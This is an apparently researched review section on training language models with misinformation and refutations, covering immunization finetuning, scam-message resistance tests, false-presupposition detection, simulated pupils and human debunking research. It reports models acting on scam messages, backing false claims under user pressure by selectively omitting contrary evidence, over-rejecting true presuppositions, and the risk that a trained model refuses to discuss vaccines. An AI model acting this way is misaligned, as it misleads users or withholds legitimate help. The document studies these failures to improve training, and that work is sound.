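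### Refutations as a vaccine

Model immunization is a proposal to train a model on ordinary true text plus a small "dose" of misinformation, in which each false claim is paired with a correction. This happens during supervised finetuning, not pretraining.

The proposal began in May 2025 with a pilot on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The training set had 500 false statements from fact-checking sources, such as the claim that COVID-19 vaccines contain microchips. The model read each statement as a prompt and learned to produce the refutation. This avoids the main problem with labels, because training never rewards the model for writing the myth. The pilot's test was small, with 100 misleading questions and 100 ordinary ones. The model had also trained on some TruthfulQA data, so any improvement may not be due entirely to the refutations.

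In later experiments on four families of open models, accuracy on TruthfulQA rose by 12 points and the rate at which models rejected misinformation rose by 30 points. The experiments also tested different doses on one model, Mistral 7B.

| Share of tokens from false claims and corrections | TruthfulQA | Misinformation rejected | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (before finetuning) | 42.3% | 47.5% | 58.4% |
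| 2% | 47.8% | 64.5% | 58.2% |
| 5% | 55.8% | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| 10% | 57.2% | 83.5% | 57.1% |
| 20% | 56.8% | 85.0% | 55.2% |

The proponents recommend 5 to 10%, since larger doses add little and make the model lose some general knowledge. The steady rise up to that point suggests the refutations themselves helped. But the first row is the model before any finetuning, so the table doesn't show how much the model would have gained from the same facts without the myths. Joshi and colleagues greatly raised another model's TruthfulQA score by finetuning it on true answers alone. Some of the gain may also come from TruthfulQA's bias toward negative answers. A better test would include true claims that sound like myths, to check whether the model rejects those too.

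The evidence therefore goes only slightly beyond a pilot. The proponents describe their argument as mainly conceptual and leave thorough testing across model sizes and subjects to future work. They also warn that a model trained heavily on health misinformation might refuse to discuss vaccines at all.

### Teaching a model to distrust false messages

Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief*, tested for this kind of side effect by finetuning two models on messages that ask the reader to do something, such as pay a fee or fill in a form. Half of the 498 examples were false notices written by other models, for which the correct response was always to take no action and suggest checking through an official channel. The other half were genuine notices, for which the correct response was to carry out the request. As in the immunization pilot, the models trained only on the reply, not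 on the false text. A control model had the same amount of training on genuine notices alone.

The team then gave the models 204 real attacks, taken from fact-checking archives and scam text messages, and 203 genuine requests. In half the tests, they first asked the model to rate how credible the message was.

| Model | Rating question first? | Harmful actions: untrained | Harmful actions: control | Harmful actions: trained on false notices | Genuine requests carried out: control | Genuine requests carried out: trained on false notices |
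|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 77.5% | 97.2% | 27.3% | 99.5% | 96.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 92.2% | 97.9% | 70.9% | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Yes | 86.8% | 98.7% | 15.5% | 99.3% | 83.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | No | 93.6% | 98.7% | 43.8% | 99.5% | 99.0% |

Training on false notices made both models much safer when they had to rate the message first, but Gemma then failed to carry out about one genuine request in six. Without the rating question, the models carried out nearly all genuine requests, but many more attacks succeeded. Llama's improvement without the question varied so much across three training runs that it could be due to chance. Most users won't ask an assistant to rate a message before acting on it, so the results without the question are probably more realistic.

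The control model matters because training on genuine notices alone made both models more likely to act on false ones. If Kanaan and colleagues had compared only with the untrained model, they would have underestimated the effect of the false notices.

These models learned to recognize suspicious messages rather than learning the facts. One false notice in the training set says that a university has closed and that students will lose their financial aid unless they reapply by 5 PM, while its genuine counterpart is a calm reminder about a volunteer fair. A model can learn to treat threats and sudden deadlines as warning signs without learning anything about the university. Many misconceptions have no such cues, and declining to act on a misconception is not the same as correcting it.

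Kanaan and colleagues also compared warnings with refutations in the prompt, where the models' parameters don't change. A short warning about possible misleading claims reduced harmful actions by 8 to 21 points in four of five models. In all five, longer messages that added a misleading example and explained why it was unreliable did no better than the short warning.

In a smaller earlier test, a warning cut harmful actions by a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model from 77% to 44%, and adding an example with its tricks named cut them to 23%. With Llama 3.1 8B, the warning worked better alone, cutting harmful actions from 52% to 20%, compared with 32% when the example was added. Adding an explanation to a warning in the prompt therefore doesn't reliably help, although training on thousands of explanations could have a different effect.

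### Leaving out the falsehood or stating the truth

A direct test would be to pretrain one model on a corpus without the myths and another on a corpus with refutations of them. The closest evidence on false claims comes from Tian and Rizoiu, who tried to repair finished models that had learned false capitals. In models from the Qwen, SmolLM2, Llama and Gemma families, the false answers persisted after further training that left out the affected countries. Training on the correct capitals suppressed the false answers but did not always repair the models' decisions.

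This result favors correction once a model has learned a falsehood, but a developer who filters before pretraining wants to prevent the model from learning it in the first place. The correction also only stated the truth, like the last document in the coughing example. It didn't mention the false capital, so the result doesn't show that seeing a myth refuted helps the model.

Maini and colleagues compared removal with rewriting in pretraining and found that rewriting worked better, but they tested harmful requests. In both their experiment and Kanaan and colleagues', models trained only on clean examples handled bad ones worse. Clean examples don't teach a model to turn something down, which both tests require, but they can teach it what to do about a heart attack, which is what it needs to answer a question about one.

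### What rewriting costs

Even a capable rewriter can lose information. Maini and colleagues first prompted for a summary without explicit details, but the results often left out critical points. A revised prompt produced text that was sometimes too long and still incomplete. Asking for a script that a teacher could read aloud worked better. Llama 3.1 8B, which wrote the final corpus, had also been unreliable at judging safety. It scored an article about robotic sunglasses as clearly unsafe, apparently because it misread a joke about the Sun's radiation as a serious claim. The same error during rewriting could turn satire into a sincere claim.

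The rewriter would do the most damage if it had learned the myth as fact. In the coughing example, the classifier passes 63 false documents to the rewriter. If the rewriter makes random mistakes and endorses the myth in 10% of these documents, the myth's share of the corpus rises from 7% to about 13%. But a rewriter that has learned the myth as fact may endorse it in all 63, and perhaps also in the one or two true documents that the classifier flagged by mistake. The myth's share would then be at least as high as before rewriting, and the rewrites would be in a polished style that models tend to favor.

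The style of rewritten text is also a drawback. Maini and colleagues used various formats, but nearly all of their published prompts ask for text that suits middle school students. If most corrections in a corpus sound like a teacher talking to children, a model might learn to correct myths mainly in that setting. But rewriting pages as conversations could make the facts easier for an assistant to use, as Abdin and colleagues argued for facts from forums.

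Rewriting also discards evidence of how people argue for a myth. The rewritten chain message keeps the claim about coughing but loses the direct instructions and the confident explanation that made it persuasive. A developer could keep the original next to the rewrite, but the model would then train on the false sentences again.

How much rewriting adds to the computation needed for training depends on the size of the model being trained. As a rule of thumb, a model with N parameters needs about 2N arithmetic operations to write a token and 6N to train on one. Writing 100 billion tokens with an 8-billion-parameter model therefore takes about 1.6 × 10²¹ operations, not counting those for reading the original pages. Training Maini and colleagues' 1.7-billion-parameter model on that text once takes about 1.0 × 10²¹, which is less than the rewriting took. For a model with 100 billion parameters,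 the same rewriting would add less than 3% to the computation needed to train on that text. A large developer could therefore use a small rewriter without adding much computation, but a small rewriter is also more likely to reproduce the misconceptions it is supposed to correct.

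## Must a model know a misconception to correct someone who holds it?

One reason to keep misconceptions in a corpus is that a model may need to know them to correct people who hold them. A good correction draws on four abilities: knowing the truth, noticing that a question takes a falsehood for granted, knowing that people believe the falsehood, and knowing the reasoning that leads them to it. Current models are much better at some of these than others. No experiment seems to have shown that any of these abilities requires training on text that endorses the misconception.

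### One correction, four abilities

Suppose a pupil thinks that 0.35 is larger than 0.4 because 35 is larger than 4. The pupil asks an assistant, "Why does my ruler put 0.35 before 0.4 if 0.35 is bigger?" In a good reply, the assistant would say that 0.4 is larger and that many people make this mistake. It would explain that 35 is larger than 4, but the 35 counts hundredths and the 4 counts tenths, and four tenths are 40 hundredths. It might then ask the pupil to compare 0.6 with 0.125, since anyone still comparing the digits as whole numbers will choose 0.125.

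| Ability | What it contributes to the reply |
|---|---|
| Knowing the truth | The statement that 0.4 is larger |
| Noticing the false presupposition | The decision to correct the question instead of inventing a reason why rulers put larger numbers first |
| Knowing that people believe the falsehood | The reassurance that the mistake is common |
| Knowing the reasoning behind it | The explanation about tenths and hundredths, and the choice of 0.6 and 0.125 as a check |

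Telling the pupil only that 0.4 is larger than 0.35 could leave them with a new false rule, such as that shorter decimals are larger. That rule works for 0.4 and 0.35 but fails for 0.4 and 0.53. Telling the pupil to write 0.4 as 0.40 has a similar weakness, because they can get the right answer by comparing 40 with 35 without learning about place value.

Different reasoning can lead to the same mistake, which is the subject of *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026). Another pupil might choose 0.35 because it has more digits. Asking both pupils to compare 0.35 with 0.004 would tell them apart, because only the one who compares 35 with 4 will get it right.

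*Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (Do, Sonkar and Sachan, 2026) cites evidence that teachers who know their pupils' misconceptions tend to have pupils who learn more, even after accounting for how well the teachers know the subject. This is a correlation, so other qualities of those teachers may explain part of it.

### Noticing a false presupposition

A presupposition is something a speaker takes for granted without stating. For *CREPE*, Yu, Min and colleagues (2022) collected about 8,400 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and found false presuppositions in 25% of them. One person asked how anything can happen if every action has an equal and opposite reaction that balances it out. The question presupposes that both forces act on the same object, but they act on different ones.

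The team asked a version of GPT-3 this question several times. Every answer discussed Newton's laws, but none identified the misunderstanding, and most contained errors of their own.

The team also built a detector that searched Wikipedia for relevant passages, and analysed the false presuppositions it missed. In 32% of these cases, the search had found passages on the right topic that did not address the presupposition. Accurate text about a subject often doesn't mention the mistakes people make about it, so a model trained only on such text would have to infer that a particular idea is wrong.

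Forum replies often address the mistake directly. In a sample of 50 replies, 68% signalled the correction with a recognisable cue, usually a negation. A developer who searched for such cues to protect corrections from a misinformation filter would therefore miss about a third of the corrections.

Models have improved a lot since then, but they still accept many false presuppositions. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, turned about 13,000 claims into questions and requests with five levels of pressure. The mildest was a neutral question, and the strongest demanded an article with evidence for the claim. The table shows how often models contradicted the false claims, averaged over the five levels. For GPT-5 Mini, the first column shows results at its minimal reasoning setting.

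| Model | Little or no reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 45.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 54.7% | 67.2% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 59.7% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 63.3% | 68.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.6% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.6% | 73.7% |

Neutral answers count as failures here, so a failure doesn't always mean that the model endorsed the false claim. At the strongest level of pressure, models with reasoning failed on 37 to 70% of false claims. A model's knowledge doesn't change with the wording of a request, so the extra failures under pressure can't come from ignorance. Some may come from following instructions, since a user who demands an article supporting a claim is asking for a one-sided text.

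Sathyanathan and colleagues also read the reasoning behind 240 answers in which two of the open models supported a false claim. In 43% of them, the models selected information favorable to the claim, left out contrary evidence or misrepresented facts. More true text in the corpus would not have helped where a model had the contrary evidence and omitted it.

In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) found that methods that caught more false presuppositions generally rejected more true ones too. They tested the methods on questions with true presuppositions as well as false ones, which the immunization experiments did not do.

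Fact-checking was the weak point. When Gemini 3 Flash checked individual presuppositions using web search, it rejected 93.7% of the false ones but accepted only 76.3% of the true ones in questions built from a database of facts. In questions about cancer, it rejected 96% of the false ones but accepted only 31% of the true ones.

The team estimated from 100 real conversations that about 13% of users' questions contain a false presupposition. Suppose that 100 questions each have one presupposition, and 13 of these are false. Gemini would correctly object to 12 of the false ones and wrongly object to 21 of the true ones at its rates on the database questions. It would wrongly object to 60 of the true ones at its rates on the cancer questions. When Wang and colleagues weighted the scores by the 13% estimate, simply asking the model the question scored best, even though models asked this way rarely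 rejected a false presupposition.

These results suggest that knowing the truth matters more than suspicion. A model has to know that a presupposition is true to accept it, and the models tended to reject presuppositions they could not verify. A corpus with many refutations and few plain statements of fact could make this tendency worse.

### Acknowledging a false belief

A model that knows a claim is false may also have trouble acknowledging that someone believes it. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur et al., 2024) tested this with KaBLE, a benchmark about belief, knowledge and fact. In one task, a user says they believe cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, then asks the model whether they believe it. The right answer is yes, even though the claim is false. The 15 models tested confirmed such false beliefs only 54.4% of the time, compared with about 80.7% when the belief belonged to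 a third person.

The journal version covers 24 models and 13,000 questions. According to Nature Asia's press release, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), models from GPT-4o onwards were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false belief than a true one when the user said "I believe". When the sentence began "Mary believes", the difference was only 1.6%. These models could evidently represent that someone holds a false belief, so their failure with "I believe" must have another cause.

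In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) identify that cause as confusion about the task: models check whether the claim is true when they were asked whether the user believes it. The researchers gave ten open models the same kind of question with different instructions, using the verbs "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain". The table shows how often the models acknowledged a false belief.

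| Instruction about fact-checking | False beliefs acknowledged |
|---|---|
| None | 48.3% |
| Required | 37.2% |
| Allowed | 56.8% |
| Forbidden | 80.7% |

Adding one sentence to the prompt recovered most of the missing performance, so the models already had the ability to acknowledge false beliefs. The user's wording also mattered. Without any instruction about fact-checking, models were 50 points worse at acknowledging false beliefs than true ones when the user said "I vaguely remember", but 14 points better when the user said "I seriously doubt". Nguyen and Salim warn that telling models not to fact-check could also suppress corrections that users need.

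In KaBLE, the user has just stated the belief, so a model doesn't need to have seen it before. The test doesn't measure whether a model knows how many people believe that knuckle cracking causes arthritis. A researcher could measure that by asking models what share of the public believes each claim in a list and comparing their answers with surveys.

### Diagnosing and imitating pupils' errors

Education research offers the best tests of whether models know the reasoning behind a mistake. *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?* (Yeltekin, 2026) used 30 documented misconceptions about the programming language Python. For example, some beginners think Python always checks both halves of a condition joined by "and", but it stops if the first half is false. These beginners will predict errors in some programs that run normally.

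Models were given 60 questions, two for each misconception. They first tried to answer them correctly. They then used a short description of the misconception to answer as someone who held it would. Finally, they saw a wrong answer and had to identify the misconception, either in their own words or from the list of 30.

| Model | Correct answers | Gave the mistaken answer on request | Diagnosed in own words | Diagnosed from the list |
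|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 95.0% | 91.7% | 98.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 96.7% | 86.7% | 96.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 85.0% | 86.7% | 91.7% |
| Qwen3 30B | 100% | 86.7% | 76.7% | 88.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 96.7% | 45.0% | 68.3% | 70.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.3% | 38.3% | 55.0% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 83.3% | 53.4% | 65.0% | 61.7% |

The strongest models did well on every task. But the two 30-billion-parameter Qwen models show that a model can be good at finding right answers and much worse at reproducing wrong ones. Yeltekin attributes the coding model's weakness to its training on large amounts of correct code, which would mean that clean data has a drawback. The 7-billion-parameter pair doesn't fit this explanation, because its coding model did better than its general one at both imitation and diagnosis. So the evidence for this explanation comes mainly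 from one pair of models, which may differ in other ways.

These results also can't show whether the strongest models needed exposure to the misconceptions in training. The catalogue of misconceptions is public, and programming forums are full of beginners' errors, so the models had probably trained on both. Another Claude model wrote the questions and graded the diagnoses, with human review, which might have slightly favored the Claude models.

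Do and colleagues tested whether models can maintain a misconception during a conversation. Seven open models played pupils who had given a wrong answer in mathematics, such as 182 − 125 = 63 (the right answer is 57), which comes from subtracting the smaller digit from the larger in each column. A teacher then gave advice about the actual mistake, gave advice about a different mistake, or said only that the answer was wrong. A real pupil should benefit most from advice about the actual mistake.

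The simulated pupils corrected themselves almost regardless of what the teacher said. On one set of problems, the largest model switched to the right answer 96% of the time after relevant advice, 94% after irrelevant advice and 93% after being told only that it was wrong. Several of the stronger models could write out reasoning that fitted the misconception, but they dropped it as soon as they were corrected. Further training made two smaller models considerably more selective about when they changed their answers.

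This failure matters less for correcting people than for simulating them. A tutor has to understand why a pupil writes 63 but doesn't have to keep believing the answer is 63. But the failure does make simulated pupils a poor test of whether a correction works, because a bad explanation would appear to work almost as often as a good one.

Finetuning experiments show what kind of text teaches a model an error. Researchers who want a model to predict pupils' mistakes typically finetune it on examples, as *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) notes. In *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) finetuned three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on algebra errors from earlier research. One error was the false rule a(bx + c) = abx + c, which is nearly the same as a rule in Krestnikov's experiments.

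The models learned the errors only from worked solutions that showed each step, not from wrong final answers alone, however many examples they received. A model trained on a single error began to apply it to problems where it didn't belong, unless correct solutions made up at least about a quarter of the training examples. Models trained on ten errors at once could still solve problems correctly, even without added correct solutions, but they needed more examples of each error than the 5 to 80 a classroom might supply.

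A corpus meant to teach a model why people make a mistake should therefore include the steps that lead to it. Those steps appear in a good refutation but not in a false answer with a warning label. However, Liu and colleagues trained models to reproduce errors on demand, which is probably harder than recognising the error in a pupil's work.

### Is knowing the truth enough?

A model that knows the truth can in principle reject any claim that contradicts it. A model that can compare decimals doesn't need to have read that 0.35 is larger than 0.4 to reject the claim. It can even guess that the person compared 35 with 4. Ravfogel and colleagues' small models recognised false statements in much this way.

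Correcting a misconception from the truth alone works best when the truth contradicts it directly. Someone who knows that a heart attack usually comes from a blocked artery still has to reason that coughing won't clear it. Without knowing about the chain message that recommends coughing, they also can't tell why a stranger expects it to help, or how many other people do.

There is some evidence that exposure helps with detection. Removing toxic text made models somewhat worse at recognising toxicity, though the same may not hold for falsehood. In an early study of misinformation, *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) pretrained models further on partisan text and built misinformation detectors from them. The text's political leanings carried over into the detectors. Training text therefore influences what a model classifies as misinformation,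 but partisan text isn't necessarily false, so the study doesn't show whether training on more falsehoods makes a model better at spotting them. More recent studies, such as Wang and colleagues', mostly prompt general assistants to check claims and don't vary the assistants' pretraining data.

Another objection to keeping misconceptions in the corpus is that the prompt can supply them instead. Filtered models could use information about a removed subject when it appeared in the prompt. In Yeltekin's study, a list of misconceptions raised Opus 5's diagnostic accuracy from 86.7% to 96.7%, though choosing from a list is easier than describing a misconception. Qwen2.5 7B did slightly worse with the list.

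People who hold a misconception tend to reveal it in their questions. Someone who asks how hard to cough during a heart attack, for example, shows that they believe coughing helps. But another person with the same belief might ask only what to do if they have a heart attack alone, without mentioning coughing. To warn them against it, the model has to know that the myth exists, either from training or from a document that a search tool retrieves.

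### Which abilities need exposure in training

A model needs true text to learn the truth, but these studies contain no evidence that it also needs to see the corresponding myth. Noticing false presuppositions looks more like a general skill, so examples about some misconceptions could plausibly teach a model to question others. Post-training may be the better place to teach this skill, since models often fail under pressure from the user.

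A model can't infer how common a belief is from the truth alone, so it has to learn this from text. But one reliable sentence saying that many people believe in cough resuscitation would convey this better than a thousand chain messages, which a model might treat as evidence that the technique works.

The case for exposing a model to misconceptions is strongest when the model needs to know the reasoning behind a mistake. A capable model might reconstruct that reasoning for a mistake about decimals, but not for a myth that arose by historical accident. Liu and colleagues showed that smaller models needed worked examples to reproduce algebra errors. Even there, the reasoning was the useful part, and a refutation can describe it without endorsing it.

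The argument that models need to know misconceptions therefore supports keeping text that describes and explains them, but gives much less support to keeping text that merely repeats them, with or without a label. To test this, a researcher could remove every mention of some misconceptions from one copy of a corpus, remove only the endorsements from a second, and leave a third unchanged. A model trained on each copy would then answer questions in which the user states the misconception, assumes it or doesn't mention it. If the second model corrected people as well as the third did, the endorsements would not have helped the third model make corrections.

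## What does research on debunking in people suggest, and where does the comparison fail?

Psychologists have studied false beliefs for about fifty years, and recent evidence suggests that a correction can safely repeat the myth it refutes. This may not hold for training data. A reader can compare a claim with what they already believe and decide whether to trust the correction, while training only makes a model better at predicting the text. The research on people is therefore more useful for deciding what a refutation should contain than for predicting what a model will learn from the false sentence in it.

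### Repetition makes claims seem truer

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, asked people to rate how certain they were that each of 60 plausible but obscure statements was true or false. The statements covered subjects such as politics, sports and the arts. Participants gave ratings in three sessions, two weeks apart, and some statements appeared in every session. Ratings rose for the repeated statements, whether true or false, but not for the others. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect and usually explain it by fluency. A repeated claim, they say, is easier to process, and people take that ease as a sign of truth.

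The newest meta-analysis, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026), pools 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Repetition raised truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations, after a correction for bias towards publishing positive results. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average repeated statement seems truer than about 64% of new ones.

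In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, Hassan and Barber (2021) showed people statements up to 27 times and found that perceived truth kept rising, but by smaller steps. *The Trajectory of Truth* (Henderson, Simons and Barr, 2021) still found the effect after a month. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* found that repetition made climate-sceptical claims more believable even to people who endorse climate science.

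The illusory truth effect was 0.47 when people simply read a claim the first time they saw it, but only 0.10 when they had to judge its truth as they first read it. Signs that a statement was false also reduced the effect, some kinds much more than others. The table shows how much each kind changed it, in standard deviations.

| Sign that the statement is false | Change in the effect | Number of results |
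|---|---|---|
| Label, such as "disputed by a fact-checker" | +0.04 | 5 |
| Wording, such as "it is unlikely that" | −0.57 | 7 |
| Unreliable source | −0.73 | 16 |
| Feedback right after the statement | −0.91 | 2 |
| Feedback at the end of the reading phase | −1.12 | 7 |

Ye and colleagues urge caution because most of these rows rest on only a few results. In one experiment they cite, labeling statements "disputed" did little, but labeling them "false" eliminated the effect. General warnings that some of the statements might be false made no clear difference.

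### Retracted claims keep their influence

The standard test of whether a correction works uses a story about a warehouse fire. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* describes the method:

1. Participants read 10 to 15 short messages about an unfolding event. An early message suggests a cause, such as carelessly stored flammable liquids.
2. A later message says that this was wrong.
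3. Participants answer questions that require inference, such as what could have caused the explosions.

Many people still mention the flammable liquids even when they remember the correction, which is known as the continued influence effect. A bare retraction typically halves the number of references to the false cause. But *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* notes that corrections often fail to bring people back to the level of those who never read the claim.

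*Examining the role of information integration in the continued influence effect* sets out the two main explanations. One is that people store both the claim and its correction in memory but recall only the claim. The other is that people build a mental model of the event, and a retraction leaves a gap in it. If the liquids didn't cause the fire, something else must have, and people may prefer a discredited cause to none. This would explain why a correction works better when it supplies another cause, such as arson. It may also explain why continued influence is less consistent for isolated facts about a person's character, a pattern that *Did he or didn't he?* discusses.

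A 2017 meta-analysis, *Debunking*, estimated that misinformation changed beliefs by 2.41 to 3.08 standard deviations and that corrections changed them by 1.14 to 1.33. People who had read both the claim and its correction still differed from people who had read neither by 0.75 to 1.06. Corrections worked less well when people had come up with their own reasons to believe the claim.

Corrections of scientific misinformation seemed to be less effective. *A meta-analysis of correction effects in science-relevant misinformation* (Chan and Albarracín, 2023) concluded that attempts to debunk it were, on average, unsuccessful. *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (Butler, DeGutis and colleagues, 2025) attributes that result to averaging two different measures. For example, suppose people rate a false claim at 2 out of 10 if they have never met it, 6 after reading it and 4 after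 reading a correction. The correction lowered belief by 2 points, but belief is still 2 points higher than if people had never met the claim. If an analyst counts the first difference as positive and the second as negative, they average to zero, although the correction undid half of the claim's effect.

In their reply, Chan and Albarracín (2025) defend the combined measure, arguing that only 28% of the experiments reported both effects and that the two sets of studies seemed to have opposite publication biases, which partly cancelled out when pooled. But they agree that corrections have an effect, which was 0.39 standard deviations when measured alone. The dispute is therefore mostly about what counts as success, and a developer faces the same choice. A refutation could make a model less likely to repeat a myth than the uncorrected text would, but still more likely than if it had never been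 trained on the myth.

### Why the fear of backfire faded

If repetition makes claims seem truer, a correction that repeats a myth might strengthen belief in it. Skurnik, Yoon and colleagues (2005), in *How Warnings about False Claims Become Recommendations*, found some evidence of this. Repeatedly telling older adults that a consumer claim was false at first helped them remember that it was false, but three days later it made them more likely to remember the claim as true. They had apparently forgotten the warning but still found the claim familiar. However, the study compared more warnings with fewer, so it doesn't show that one correction is worse than none.

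A familiarity backfire effect strictly means that people believe a myth more after a correction than before it, or more than people who never encountered the myth. According to *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, the only clear demonstration was in another study by Skurnik, Yoon and Schwarz, which they never published. People read a flyer that set "myths" against "facts" about the flu vaccine. Half an hour later, they remembered many of the myths as facts, and they viewed the vaccine less favorably than people who had not read the flyer. A version with only the facts made people more willing to be vaccinated. Because of such findings, researchers advised communicators to mention myths as little as possible.

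Later experiments pointed the other way. In 2017, Ecker, Hogan and Lewandowsky gave people news reports that contained a false detail and then corrected it with an alternative explanation. The corrections helped whether they repeated the false detail, alluded to it or didn't mention it, but the ones that repeated it helped most, as Flynn and Li report in *Reminders and repetition of misinformation*.

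In the same year, Swire-Thompson, Ecker and Lewandowsky tested how correcting common myths and confirming facts affected people's beliefs. Poynter (2017), a journalism institute, reports that both brief and detailed corrections sharply reduced belief in the myths, and neither backfired. The benefit faded somewhat over time, especially in people over 65, and confirming a fact had a more lasting effect than retracting a myth. Familiarity may partly explain this, since it seems to weaken corrections over time without making them counterproductive.

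More recent studies looked for backfire under conditions that should favor it. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* gave people corrections of claims they had never heard, and found no backfire even a week later. Backfire appeared only in one type of response, among readers who had reason to distrust the correction. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* repeated an earlier study of vaccine myths and also found no backfire.

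Poor measurement may explain some of the earlier reports. Kemp et al. (2024), citing Swire-Thompson et al. (2020, 2022), note that the effect of repeating a myth depends on a study's design and materials. If people's ratings vary at random between two tests, some people will seem to believe a myth more after the correction even if nobody's belief has changed. A control group that rates the myth twice without a correction would reveal this.

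### Refutation texts and how to write them

For decades, science teachers have used refutations, which education researchers call refutation texts. *The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions* (Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues, 2024) pooled 76 studies with 10,265 participants. Each study compared a refutation text with an ordinary text that covered the same information.

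Studies comparing refutation texts with ordinary texts are the closest human evidence on whether to add refutations to a corpus or only the plain truth. Refutation texts increased accurate beliefs by 0.37 standard deviations more than ordinary texts did, and reduced inaccurate beliefs by 0.38 more, although only ten studies measured inaccurate beliefs. They did not significantly change attitudes. None of the 26 other factors examined, such as the topic or the reader's background, clearly changed the benefit.

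One theory is that a refutation makes readers think of the misconception and the correct account together, so they notice the conflict and can revise their beliefs. Refutations don't always help, and the benefit doesn't always last. In *Refuting misconceptions in medical physiology*, medical students learned no more from refutation texts than from standard ones. *An Attempt to Correct Erroneous Ideas Among Teacher Education Students* describes an earlier experiment in which refutations corrected teachers' misconceptions about education, but the effect disappeared within a month. The teachers' plans to use methods based on those misconceptions never changed.

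*The Debunking Handbook 2020*, a guide by a group of misinformation researchers, recommends that a correction start with the fact, warn that a myth is coming, explain how the myth misleads and end with the fact again. It should also give people an alternative explanation to replace the myth. For the coughing myth, this might read:

> Anyone with chest pains should call an ambulance at once. A false message tells people to cough hard instead. It misapplies a technique that hospital staff sometimes use with monitored patients whose heart rhythm suddenly fails. Most heart attacks come from a blocked artery, which coughing can't clear, so anyone with chest pains should call an ambulance.

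The order of myth and fact in a correction probably matters less than the content. Four experiments in *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* found only small differences between formats, including myth-first and fact-first ones.

### Reading and training are different

Refutation texts are meant for readers who already hold a misconception, but a model early in pretraining has none to revise. The nearest human equivalent is someone who first learns of a myth from its correction, and such people rarely end up believing it.

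Finetuned models often come to believe a false claim they were trained on, and *Believe It or Not* found that this happens even with explicit disclaimers. In a study of people, this would count as backfire. The models trained on thousands of documents about one claim, though, while people in backfire experiments read a few sentences. Even so, the evidence that refutations are safe for people can't show that they are safe as training data.

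People also judge the source of a correction. In *Corrections of Scientific Misinformation are Impacted by Source Traits*, readers believed a correction more when its source seemed expert and honest. Before training, a model has no loyalties and no experience of any source, so it can learn to weigh sources only from patterns in the text. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found only a small effect from this kind of learning in their experiment.

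People and models also forget differently. People lose the details of a correction over days, whatever else they read, while a model's parameters stay the same until further training changes them. But people and models may be similar in what they retain. Psychologists have found that people remember the gist of a text longer than exact details such as numbers. Tian and Rizoiu asked models trained on the false bushfire posts how many people had been charged with deliberately lighting fires. They then checked whether each answer was above 50 and whether it was above 100, since the true number, 24, is below both. As training continued, the number of answers giving the false figure of 183 fell from 22 to 3 out of 48, but the number of failed checks rose from 78 to 86 out of 96. The models had lost the exact figure but still usually gave one that was far too high. The posts explain only part of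 this, because models trained on neutral text also failed 68 checks.

Reading a prompt resembles human reading more than training does, but its effects differ from those of training. Sutradhar and Roger translated models' internal activations into words and counted terms such as "false" and "wrong". These terms were common when an ordinary model had a false claim in its prompt, and if the model went along with the claim, it nearly always named the prompt as the source. In models finetuned on the same claim, the terms were about as rare as they were for true statements. A model can therefore follow a false claim in its prompt while still representing it as false, but finetuning seems to remove the distinction between that claim and a true one.

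Experiments that repeat claims in a prompt are therefore weak evidence about repetition in a corpus, and their results conflict. In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) gave four models a simulated news feed with repeated items. Only Gemma 3 4B showed the human pattern, in which repetition specifically raises ratings of truth. Qwen2.5 7B rated repeated items higher on every quality, GPT-5-nano rated them slightly less true, and Llama 3.1 8B rated them higher for truth but lower for other qualities.

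### Predictions for training data

The human findings still suggest several predictions about training data. Researchers have tested only some of them.

| Finding in people | Prediction for a corpus | Evidence from models |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition raises belief, with diminishing returns | More copies of a myth make a model favor it more, up to a point | Supported by experiments with planted text |
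| Labels do less than other signs of falsity | Tagging a myth does less than explaining what is wrong with it | Disclaimers mostly failed in finetuning; no direct comparison with explanations in pretraining |
| Refutations work better than plain facts | Refutations correct a myth better than the same facts without the myth | No matched test in pretraining |
| An alternative explanation helps | A refutation that gives the right answer works better than a bare denial | No separate test |
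| The order of myth and fact matters little | Developers can put either one first | No direct test |
| Corrected claims still affect inference | A model can give the right answer but still reason from the myth | Mixed |

The prediction that a refutation works better when it offers an alternative explanation is plausible for models too, but for a different reason than in people. A bare denial lowers the probability of the myth without making any particular answer more likely. If the refutation also includes the advice to call an ambulance, it makes that answer more likely.

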